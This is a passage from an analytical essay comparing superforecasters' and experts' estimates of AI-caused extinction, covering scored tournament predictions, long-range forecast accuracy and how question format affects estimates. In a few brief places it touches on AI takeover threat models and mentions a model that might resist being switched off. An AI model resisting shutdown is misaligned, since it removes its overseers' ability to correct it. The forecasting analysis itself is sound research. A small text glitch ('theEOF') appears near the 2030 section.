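The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their figures multiply to a 42% chance that all three are true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave the last three only a 0.5% chance of all being true if the first three are, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. The largest gap is on the fifth premise, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs and the other reviewers' is ten times theirs. Typical superforecasters in this project thus accepted that safe AI would be hard to build but, much like James, expected people to contain the damage.

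The other reviewers' overall median was less than three times the superforecasters'. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, 0.00002%, and Nate Soares gave the highest, over 77%. Several reviewers were pessimistic about one premise and optimistic about another, so their overall estimates were lower than the medians for the separate premises suggest. Soares objected to the whole structure, arguing that survival was the outcome that required many things to go right.

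The superforecasters' medians for the premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave directly. The product of medians need not match the median of direct estimates, but this difference is what one would expect if splitting the argument into premises had lowered their estimates. Good Judgment had asked the reviewers about this possibility. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance to the kind of AI described in the first premise but only 40% to AGI by the same year. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure that this could explain such a large gap.

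Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters because the written reviews weren't very persuasive, Carlsmith had already expected other thoughtful people to give lower numbers, and the superforecasters' record covers much shorter periods. Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer on the last premise, which is largely ethical.

### Which claim is extraordinary

In the 2023 study, both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would disappear within one human lifetime, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than they are.

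Humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural disasters rarely kill everyone, but much weaker evidence about a technology that has never existed before. The history of new technologies is more relevant, and it favors the skeptics because people have often predicted upheavals that arrived slowly or not at all. However, that history supports their view only if AI remains a technology that people use.

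The concerned group compared the arrival of AI with the arrival of humans, after which many large mammals died out while ants, cockroaches and raccoons did well. This comparison doesn't produce a single number, because a forecaster still has to decide whether people would be more like mammoths or more like ants, and that depends on the disputed questions about goals and resources.

In a recorded call, Wesley asked whether Blake would still rely on humanity's record of survival if much more intelligent aliens arrived and wanted a different atmosphere. If so, they disagreed about how hard people are to kill, and if not, about whether AI would resemble the aliens. Blake thought the disagreement could be a mixture of both. Blake also thought the world was complicated enough that countless unforeseen events could interrupt the path to extinction. Wesley asked why nearly all unforeseen events should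 be good for people, when most random arrangements of atoms contain no people.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two groups differ in ways that extend beyond AI, including how far they trust theoretical arguments. They don't know why, but mention training, personality and social incentives as possible causes.

The quotations in the study fit this explanation well, but they are weak evidence that a general outlook caused the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that people who disagreed only about facts would change their minds when they learned new ones. They also acknowledge that participants learned little about the future of AI in two months of discussion, so the lack of convergence is unsurprising whether the disagreement was about facts or came from a general outlook. A better test would compare how the same people judge theoretical arguments on unrelated subjects. The XPT offers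 some indirect support for the general-outlook explanation, because its participants' estimates for AI, nuclear war and pathogens were correlated.

### Facts, causes and values

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from public debate. The study used several language models to extract arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where leading supporters and critics of AI have appeared. It sorted the premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. On existential risk, the speakers differed mainly about causes, and the study found no significant disagreement about values. Optimists thought that designers could determine how a complex system behaves, while pessimists expected important behavior to emerge that nobody had designed.

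One skeptic in FRI's study thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response, since both were far too high. Part of the disagreement over Carlsmith's argument, however, is about what counts as a catastrophe. The superforecasters' median for his sixth premise implies that permanent loss of power would probably not be an existential catastrophe. This judgment alone makes the product of their estimates for his premises less than half of what it would be with Carlsmith's estimate of 95%. This difference doesn't apply to the XPT's question about deaths.

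### Whether the reasons produced the numbers

People can make a forecast first and look for reasons afterwards. *Why They Disagree* covers only the reasoning that speakers expressed, which may differ from what convinced them. The XPT's summaries are even harder to connect to individual forecasts because teams wrote them.

Some XPT forecasters may have started from other people's estimates. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts' median at the first stage was 6%. The experts may have been convinced by the same arguments as the earlier forecasters, or they may have stayed close to a number they had just read.

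Blake's call with Wesley is the clearest case of a forecaster giving reasons that don't obviously fit the forecast. Blake said that current safeguards didn't look sufficient, that people might not invent better ones in time, and that AI might become able to kill everyone. Wesley couldn't see how these views led to a forecast of about one in a thousand. Blake conceded that the views might look inconsistent with the forecast, but didn't change it during the call.

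However, a forecast can be better than the explanation that comes with it. Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight each consideration deserves, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in judging this. Such judgment is hard to put into words, so superforecasters could write unconvincing reviews and still make the more accurate forecasts.

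## Scoring the tournament's short-range AI predictions

Superforecasters may give unconvincing reasons and still forecast better than experts, so the obvious check is to score some forecasts. In September 2025, FRI published its analysis of the 38 XPT questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters had given much lower probabilities than experts to the progress AI made, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

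### Four forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual result on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. The last column shows the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
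| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

MATH consists of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, and the AI has to work out each answer instead of choosing from a list. When researchers released the test in January 2021, the best model got about 7% right, while computer science students got between 40% and 90%, according to Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's *Language models surprised us* (2023). Matthew Barnett, commenting on their article, thought the test was easier than the students' scores suggest, because many problems need only routine calculation and the students had an hour to do twenty by hand. The best AI score had reached 94.8% by January 2025, according to Barnett's forecasting question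 on Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). Vals AI no longer adds new models to *MATH 500*, its leaderboard for a version of the test, because the leading ones all score about 96%.

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on a wide range of academic and professional subjects. Guessing would score about 25%, and specialists answering questions in their own subjects would score about 90%. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

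At the Olympiad in July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about AI's progress. The five problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. If there had been two very hard problems instead of one, the same systems might have missed gold that year, in which case the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked reasonable.

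For questions about a number or a year, participants gave percentiles, such as the year by which they thought an event had only a 5% chance of happening. FRI therefore had to infer the probability of the actual result from a few points on each person's distribution. This probably makes the Olympiad ratio of 3.7 the least reliable of the four. If someone's 5th percentile for the first gold medal was 2027, they gave 2025 less than 5%, but how much less depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

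Two forecasters can also expect nearly the same result but give very different probabilities to an extreme one. Suppose one expects a test score of 70, with a standard deviation of 10, and the other expects 72, with a standard deviation of 15. The first gives a 7% chance to a score of 85 or more, and the second gives it a 19% chance. This could explain why the XPT's two groups had similar median forecasts for these tests but gave very different probabilities to what happened. The experts may have been less certain of their forecasts rather than much more optimistic about AI.

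Neither group did well. If each of the four results is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 1.17 and the superforecasters' is 1.64, both worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

### Why the ratios don't multiply to 65

Each ratio in the table measures how much better the experts' forecasts fit that result. Multiplying them gives 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65. On that figure, someone who started out undecided about which group understood AI progress better would be more than 98% sure it was the experts.

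That would be right only if each result were just as surprising to someone who already knew the others. But a superforecaster who learned that models had reached 90% on MATH would surely have raised their estimates for MMLU and the Olympiad. All four results reflected the same surprise, which was that language models improved faster than most people expected.

If any AI progress fast enough to win Olympiad gold by 2025 would also have produced the other three results, the probability of all four is just the probability of gold, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The combined evidence then favors the experts by 3.7 to 1, and the undecided person ends up 79% sure instead of 98%. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, since reading a long story and proving a theorem are different skills, but it is much closer to 4 than to 65.

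The small number of experts is another reason for caution. FRI gave each participant only some of the shorter-range questions. Nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and too few answered the computing-cost questions for FRI to analyze their answers separately. If the experts' figures in the table come from similarly few people, replacing one or two of them could have changed the figures noticeably.

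### Earlier warnings and the cost of training

The XPT's superforecasters could have known that language models were beating forecasts, because the results of an earlier contest were public four months before the XPT closed. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran that contest in mid-2021, and superforecasters at Hypermind predicted how well language models would score on benchmarks in June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU, but the best model got 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%.

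AI specialists hadn't done better at that stage. Cotra and Piper report that Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the contest's forecasters did, and thought he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. A year later he made new forecasts for July 2023, and both results fell near the middle of the range he gave. He seems to have learned from the surprise, though he is only one person. Many AI researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

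Participants also underestimated spending on AI. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their forecasts with later estimates. The median superforecaster expected the computing for the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but at least one run had already cost more by 2023. The forecasts for how much computing a dollar would buy were also wrong by then, partly because some participants had used old prices and unknowingly predicted future prices above current ones.

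For 2030, both groups expected the largest run to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Cotra and Piper's article, cited charts in the tournament report showing that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after the discussions, while superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Finnveden thought the experts' forecasts were too low even at the start, in which case the discussions made them worse. Participants who argued for low figures wrote that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that companies were cutting back.

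Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, suspected that superforecasters defer to each other too much. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* provides a little evidence for this. It reports that the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI narrowed by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread widened by 35%. But people who share good information also converge, and nine experts are too small a sample to show much about spread.

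80,000 Hours cites the failed forecasts about training and the superforecasters' lack of AI expertise when discussing how much weight to give their predictions of when AGI will arrive. That seems reasonable for forecasts of AI progress.

### Equal accuracy over all 38 questions

Besides AI, the resolved questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. FRI compared participants' accuracy in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison group from the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

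The experts' forecasts about clean energy were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

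The comparison is between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields, so the people who misjudged hydrogen were presumably climate specialists, and their mistakes don't offset the AI experts' better results. But in both fields the specialists expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate in AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate in clean energy, where it was slow. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore come from a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own field. Two fields are too few to distinguish that tendency from real knowledge of AI.

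The Forecasting Research Institute also tested two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Individual participants, including superforecasters, did not beat either rule. Similarly, in Tetlock's early study, a rule that always predicted more of the same slightly outscored the average expert.

The rules did well partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a cautious forecaster can score nearly the same as a careless one who assumes that nothing ever happens. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0002 and 0.0018. Equal accuracy on these questions is therefore weak evidence about who would notice an unusual change coming. The no-change rule would have failed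 badly on MATH, where it would have predicted that the best score would stay at around 50%.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals. There was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than predicting no change, but no evidence that they were more accurate than predicting that the trend would continue. The estimates of 3% and 0.38% are also medians, so individual participants' scores probably understate how seriously to take them. But taking a median removes only errors that differ from person to person, not those that nearly everyone makes, such as the mistake about language models.

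### Accuracy and worry

FRI divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on short-range questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy therefore gave little reason to prefer low estimates of extinction risk.

How much this rules out depends on the sample size. With all 169 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be significant by the usual test, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.21. For the 29 AI experts alone, those figures are about 0.37 and 0.5.

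The accuracy scores are also noisy, because each person's score comes from at most 38 questions, many of them closely related, and some people were just lucky. If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as about 0.21, close to the limit of what the study could reliably detect. The result is therefore evidence against a strong link between accuracy and low or high estimates, but the study could easily have missed a modest one.

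The comparison of the two groups has the same weakness. With 80 to 90 people in each, a difference would have to be about 0.3 standard deviations to be significant, and larger still if one accounts for everyone having faced the same few surprises. The actual difference of 0.18 is too small to count as evidence that either group was better, but superforecasters could still be somewhat better or worse than experts.

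Scoring participants only on the AI questions would mostly measure how fast they had expected language models to improve, because one surprise lay behind the four results. Even perfect scoring would barely separate the third of participants most worried about AI from the least worried third, since the two groups had made nearly the same forecasts for the next few years.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a later contest in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Cotra, who had warned in 2023 that there would be more surprises, came third. But half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected it by 2040. Because so few contestants expected slow progress, a high rank shows skill at predicting AI but is little evidence of whether fast or slow expectations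 are more accurate.

### The questions for 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that advanced AI could be dangerous, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the forecasts and the number of people who made them.

| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
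|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts from all fields (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

If Bostrom does so, the AI experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, though the experts' 9% comes from a small sample of five people. The AI experts' probability would be only three times that of the experts from all fields. If Bostrom doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome just 1.09 times the probability that the AI experts did, so a no would be much less informative than a yes.

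AI has improved quickly since the first 38 questions resolved. The evaluation group METR measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel in April and May 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the length at 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. That is an easier standard than 80%, but METR also found that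 the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

This pace makes the superforecasters' 1% look too low, but it doesn't make a yes from Bostrom likely. He may require an AGI to have abilities well beyond completing long software tasks, such as physical skill or sound judgment in unfamiliar situations. In the spring of 2026 the LEAP experts gave only a 25% chance that a majority of their panel would agree by 2039 that AGI exists, even assuming that it happens this century. Bostrom could also say yes long before a panel does, or never make a clear statement.

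The XPT's question about "advanced AI" has more definite criteria. One system has to do four things:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to catch it out
- answer questions well across many expert fields
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

Today's leading models would very probably meet the criteria for answering questions and programming. To settle the other two, somebody would have to run the tests on the same system. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of such a system before 2035, while the AI experts gave a 5% chance of one before 2029. If the question resolves yes by 2030, that would be further evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, but it would largely overlap with the evidence from MATH and the Olympiad.

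Some of the economic questions, on labor force participation in rich countries and the share of US output that comes from software and information services, may be more useful. The superforecasters doubted that very capable AI would quickly transform the economy, and by the autumn of 2026 it hadn't had a large effect on growth or employment. If that is still true in 2030, the superforecasters will have been wrong about what AI can do but right about how slowly it changes the world, and the
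 dispute about extinction is closer to theEOF second issue.

The questions about AI catastrophe will also resolve in 2030, but they will provide little evidence unless a catastrophe happens. If none does, the result will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. FRI also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk, which would be a better test than the one it could run in 2025. Its relevance to risk by the end of the century depends on how well that skill carries over to forecasts decades ahead.

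### From speed to danger

The scored forecasts are good evidence that superforecasters misjudged how fast AI would improve. Concluding that they also misjudged how dangerous it is requires some further reason to think the two errors are correlated.

The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was low partly because they doubted that AGI would come soon, and that doubt now looks weaker. Some also dismissed the danger because they thought AI was mostly hype, and the test results are direct evidence against that view. More generally, forecasters who expect little danger because the world usually changes slowly should trust that assumption less after a large and sudden change in AI.

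But the superforecasters' median was still only 1% when FRI asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The rest of their optimism came from other beliefs, such as that AI would have no reason to kill everyone, or that governments would act after the first serious accidents. A score on MATH is no evidence about either belief, because it measures whether a model can find answers that people already know. A model could get them all right whether or not it would resist being switched off.

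The forecasts of explosive economic growth come closest to linking the speed of AI progress with its danger, but they are also among the least reliable. Karger regards the disagreement over such growth as a key to the disagreement about risk. Hadshar shows that only five of the AI experts who took the later survey had forecast in the tournament whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Their median probability was 25%. When FRI asked 23 AI experts the question in the survey, the median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%.

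Those 23 experts also gave a 15% chance to the same kind of growth by 2070, three times the chance they gave it by 2100. These forecasts are inconsistent, because any such growth that occurs by 2070 has also occurred by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.75% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. These figures are medians, which can mislead when different people answer each question, but nearly the same people answered both. Many participants on both sides seem to have had no settled view of the event that was supposed to explain their disagreement.

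The experts also underestimated AI's progress, giving Olympiad gold by 2025 only an 8.6% chance. If faster progress is a reason to worry more, the experts should worry more too. If both groups tripled their odds of extinction from AI by 2100, the superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.38% to 1.1% and the experts' from 3% to 8.5%, still more than seven times as high. The superforecasters were more surprised and should perhaps change their estimates by more, but they would have to multiply their odds by eight to reach even the experts' original 3%.

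## How far forecasting skill reaches: long horizons and very small probabilities

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 XPT questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored, but even if one group had clearly done better, that would not have settled their dispute about extinction by 2100. Those questions all closed within three years, while 2100 is decades away and both groups consider extinction by then very unlikely. Someone could be excellent at forecasting next year's elections and poor at forecasting distant or improbable events.

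The Good Judgment Project did not test forecasting over long horizons or of very small probabilities. According to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) in *False Dichotomy Alert*, the project's questions were short-range, and the question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They avoided questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow. Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2030 is much more like the nuclear war question than the ones they used.

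Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare disasters, and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" because they thought tournaments were the wrong tool for measuring extreme risks. Tetlock and two colleagues replied that the program had never aimed to measure such risks. They expected the gains from superforecasting methods to shrink toward zero as events became rarer, and wrote that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could handle extreme risks.

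Their own rough figures show how this could happen. Suppose a superforecaster and an ordinary forecaster each raise the alarm for half of the events that happen, but the superforecaster also raises it for 16% of the events that don't happen, and the ordinary forecaster for 31%. If half of all the events happen, 76% of the superforecaster's alarms are correct, compared with 62% of the ordinary forecaster's. If only one event in a hundred happens, the figures fall to 3% and 1.6%. The superforecaster's alarms are still nearly twice as likely to be correct, but almost all of both forecasters' alarms are false. Even this assumes that superforecasters distinguish rare events as well as common ones.

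### Accuracy over weeks and over decades

In the Good Judgment data, the superforecasters' lead was smaller in relative terms when the outcome was further away. Based on the scores Mellers and colleagues reported, the superforecasters' error was 56% to 73% smaller than the other groups' in the last week of a question, but only 34% to 46% smaller in the first week. These forecasts spanned only a few months, and there is no obvious way to extend the decline to 78 years.

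There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts are over decades. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy complains that people argue for or against such forecasts by listing a few old ones that look prescient or failed badly. A proper experiment takes at least ten years, and old predictions are a poor substitute because many are too vague to grade. Open Philanthropy adds that even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if the necessary information is secret or untrustworthy.

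*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is the best available study. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his larger project on political experts, Tetlock asked a few specialists and educated generalists for quick forecasts of events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these came due in 2022. The study scored their forecasts of which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which would undergo border changes or lose a region to secession.

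The scores below use the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, so always answering 50% scores 0.25. The base-rate rule gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened.

| Subject and years ahead | Share that happened | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
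| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

This rule is harder to beat than it sounds because it uses the true frequencies, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The nuclear specialists' error was still only half the rule's after 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within that time and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists. Error also grew two and a half times as fast as on the nuclear questions, and most of the forecasters' lead over the rule had disappeared by 25 years.

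This is real evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead on some subjects, but it is thin. Only 47 people took part, 15 of them nuclear specialists, and the nuclear results depend on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects because forecasters had a chance of being accurate on them. Nobody in the study was a superforecaster, since the label didn't exist yet.

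The study can't distinguish between forecasts of 0.38% and 3%, because participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and were told to choose zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Zeros made up 65% of the answers. A typical XPT superforecaster and a typical AI expert would both have answered zero.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the errors and extended it to longer horizons. On this projection, both groups would still beat a constant answer of 50% on nuclear weapons after 100 years, but on borders their advantage would disappear soon after 50 years. A constant 50% is a low bar for rare events, because its error on nuclear weapons at 25 years was already well over twice that of the base-rate rule.

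### Forecasts of nuclear war to 2097

In 1997, Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. These forecasts are the nearest precedent for the XPT's. The columns marked "at a constant risk" show what each group's average ten-year forecast would imply for longer periods if the yearly risk never changed. For 100 years, the formula is 1 − (1 − ten-year risk)¹⁰.

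| Nuclear use within | Specialists | Specialists, at a constant risk | Generalists | Generalists, at a constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages fit a constant risk fairly well, while the generalists' forecasts rose far too slowly, unless they expected the danger to fade. People often underestimate how quickly a small risk adds up, so extending a good short-range forecast to a century is a separate skill. The specialists' averages are crude, though, because they could choose only 0%, 10% and so on. An average of 5% probably means that about half of them chose 0% and half chose 10%.

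The specialists got better scores for the first 25 years because they had given war a lower probability and no war occurred. Those scores don't help choose between the two groups' forecasts for 2097, which are nearly the same. The XPT has the reverse problem, since its participants mostly agreed about the next few years and disagreed about 2100.

Participants who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher forecasts of nuclear war, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for the 10-year forecasts to 0.77 for the 100-year ones. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the idea that people rely more on broad beliefs about the world at longer horizons, where specific evidence is scarce. This makes it more plausible that a general sense of how fragile the world is also influenced the XPT's estimates for 2100.

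### How many questions it would take

Suppose one forecaster gives every event on a list a 0.4% chance and another gives every event 3%. On a list of 38 questions, the number FRI has scored, the first expects 0.15 events and the second expects 1.1. Even if the second is right, there is a 31% chance that nothing happens, and the first would then score better.

A longer list would help. If each event has probability *p* and the *n* events are independent, the chance that at most two of them happen is:

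(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½*n*(*n* − 1)*p*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻²

With 210 questions, the chance that two or fewer of the events happen is about 95% if *p* is 0.4% and about 5% if *p* is 3%. A judge who sided with the 3% forecaster if three or more events happened, and with the 0.4% forecaster otherwise, would therefore be wrong about one time in twenty, whichever forecaster was right. Distinguishing the two groups' medians for extinction by 2030, which were 0.0001% and 0.02%, would take about 15,000 questions.

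Ordinary tournaments have enough questions to tell a 0.4% forecast from a 3% one, but too few of those questions are about events that unlikely. The Good Judgment Project had more than 400 questions over four years, nearly all about events with a fair chance of happening. Its scoring would also have made the difference look trivial. If one forecaster says 0.4% and another says 3%, whichever is right can expect to lead by only 2 × (0.03 − 0.004)² = 0.00135 per question on the Brier scale from 0 to 2. The superforecasters' lead over other volunteers in a question's first week was about a hundred times as large.

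The 210 events would also have to be independent, and events in AI aren't, since one surprise about language models threw off several XPT forecasts at once. If the questions came in groups of ten that always resolved the same way, the judge would need 2,100 questions. Organizers could more easily collect questions about rare events in unrelated fields that resolve within a year, such as whether a large earthquake will hit a particular region. That would test whether people can estimate small probabilities, but mostly for events with a known frequency, unlike extinction.

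### When people answer in odds

People's estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. FRI surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the XPT. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, FRI showed people from the same sample ten events with their probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement drew attention to the result:

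| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The reader called this strong evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. Someone asked for a percentage thinks of numbers between 1 and 99, and the lightning example brings much smaller ones to mind.

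FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. One commenter thought a list of very rare events would have more influence than the switch to odds. The reader who raised the issue suspected the format, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages for things like elections. To that reader, 0.1% feels low and one in a thousand feels high, although they are equal. The commenter proposed separating the two effects by giving one group percentages with rare examples (0.0003% for lightning) and another group odds with common ones (1 in 6 for a die roll).

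The answers given as odds aren't obviously better. XPT superforecasters put the risk of extinction from non-human causes alone, such as asteroids, at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's estimate for all causes combined, 1 in 15 million, is about 650 times lower. Most members of the public probably had no settled estimate and came up with one to fit the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) published comparison covers only the public. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be huge. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold, the median estimates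 for extinction from AI would be about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for experts, making the experts slightly less worried.

That example is extreme. If the format lowered both groups' estimates by the same factor, the experts' estimate would still be eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt the absolute level of both medians than to doubt that the groups disagree. It also weakens the argument that the experts' figures are supported by similar ones the public gave independently, because the public's 2% for AI is close to the experts' 3% only when people answer in percentages.

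### Better ways to ask

Psychologists have long known that people tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then overestimate their probability. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues compared this to the physics of very small particles, where measuring something disturbs it. One of their remedies is to break a compound event into a tree of less extreme steps, so that forecasters don't have to estimate a tiny probability directly. Another is to fix the probability and ask for the quantity, for instance how high the death toll from some cause would have to be before the forecaster thought it less than 0.1% likely.

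*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes two tests that FRI planned after the tournament for forecasters with good records. One would check whether their judgments of tiny probabilities contradict each other, and the other whether they are accurate in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probability. Simulations get around the shortage of questions because researchers can run one a million times and watch an event with a 0.4% chance happen about 4,000 times. FRI was also trying out comparisons, in which people judge whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

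These methods could show whether a forecaster can tell 0.4% from 3%, but not which figure is right for AI. Someone has to decide how the simulated world works, and that is much of what the two sides disagree about. A year after Morris described the plans, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers still didn't know how to elicit forecasts of improbable events.

One reader of the plans suggested narrowing estimates down in stages, first choosing a broad range, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The same reader thought most errors would be overestimates, because people so rarely think about one-in-100-million events that they use 0.001% for anything extremely unlikely. If so, both of the XPT's medians for extinction from AI may be too high.

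Another commenter on Morris's post suspected that many participants had estimated the risk of a disaster short of extinction. A disaster that kills 99.99% of humanity would leave 160 times as many survivors as the XPT's definition of extinction allows, so participants who pictured one like that would have given too high a number. The commenter suggested also asking about several smaller levels of loss, to see whether people's estimates fall as the disaster gets worse.

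### Whether the skill carries over

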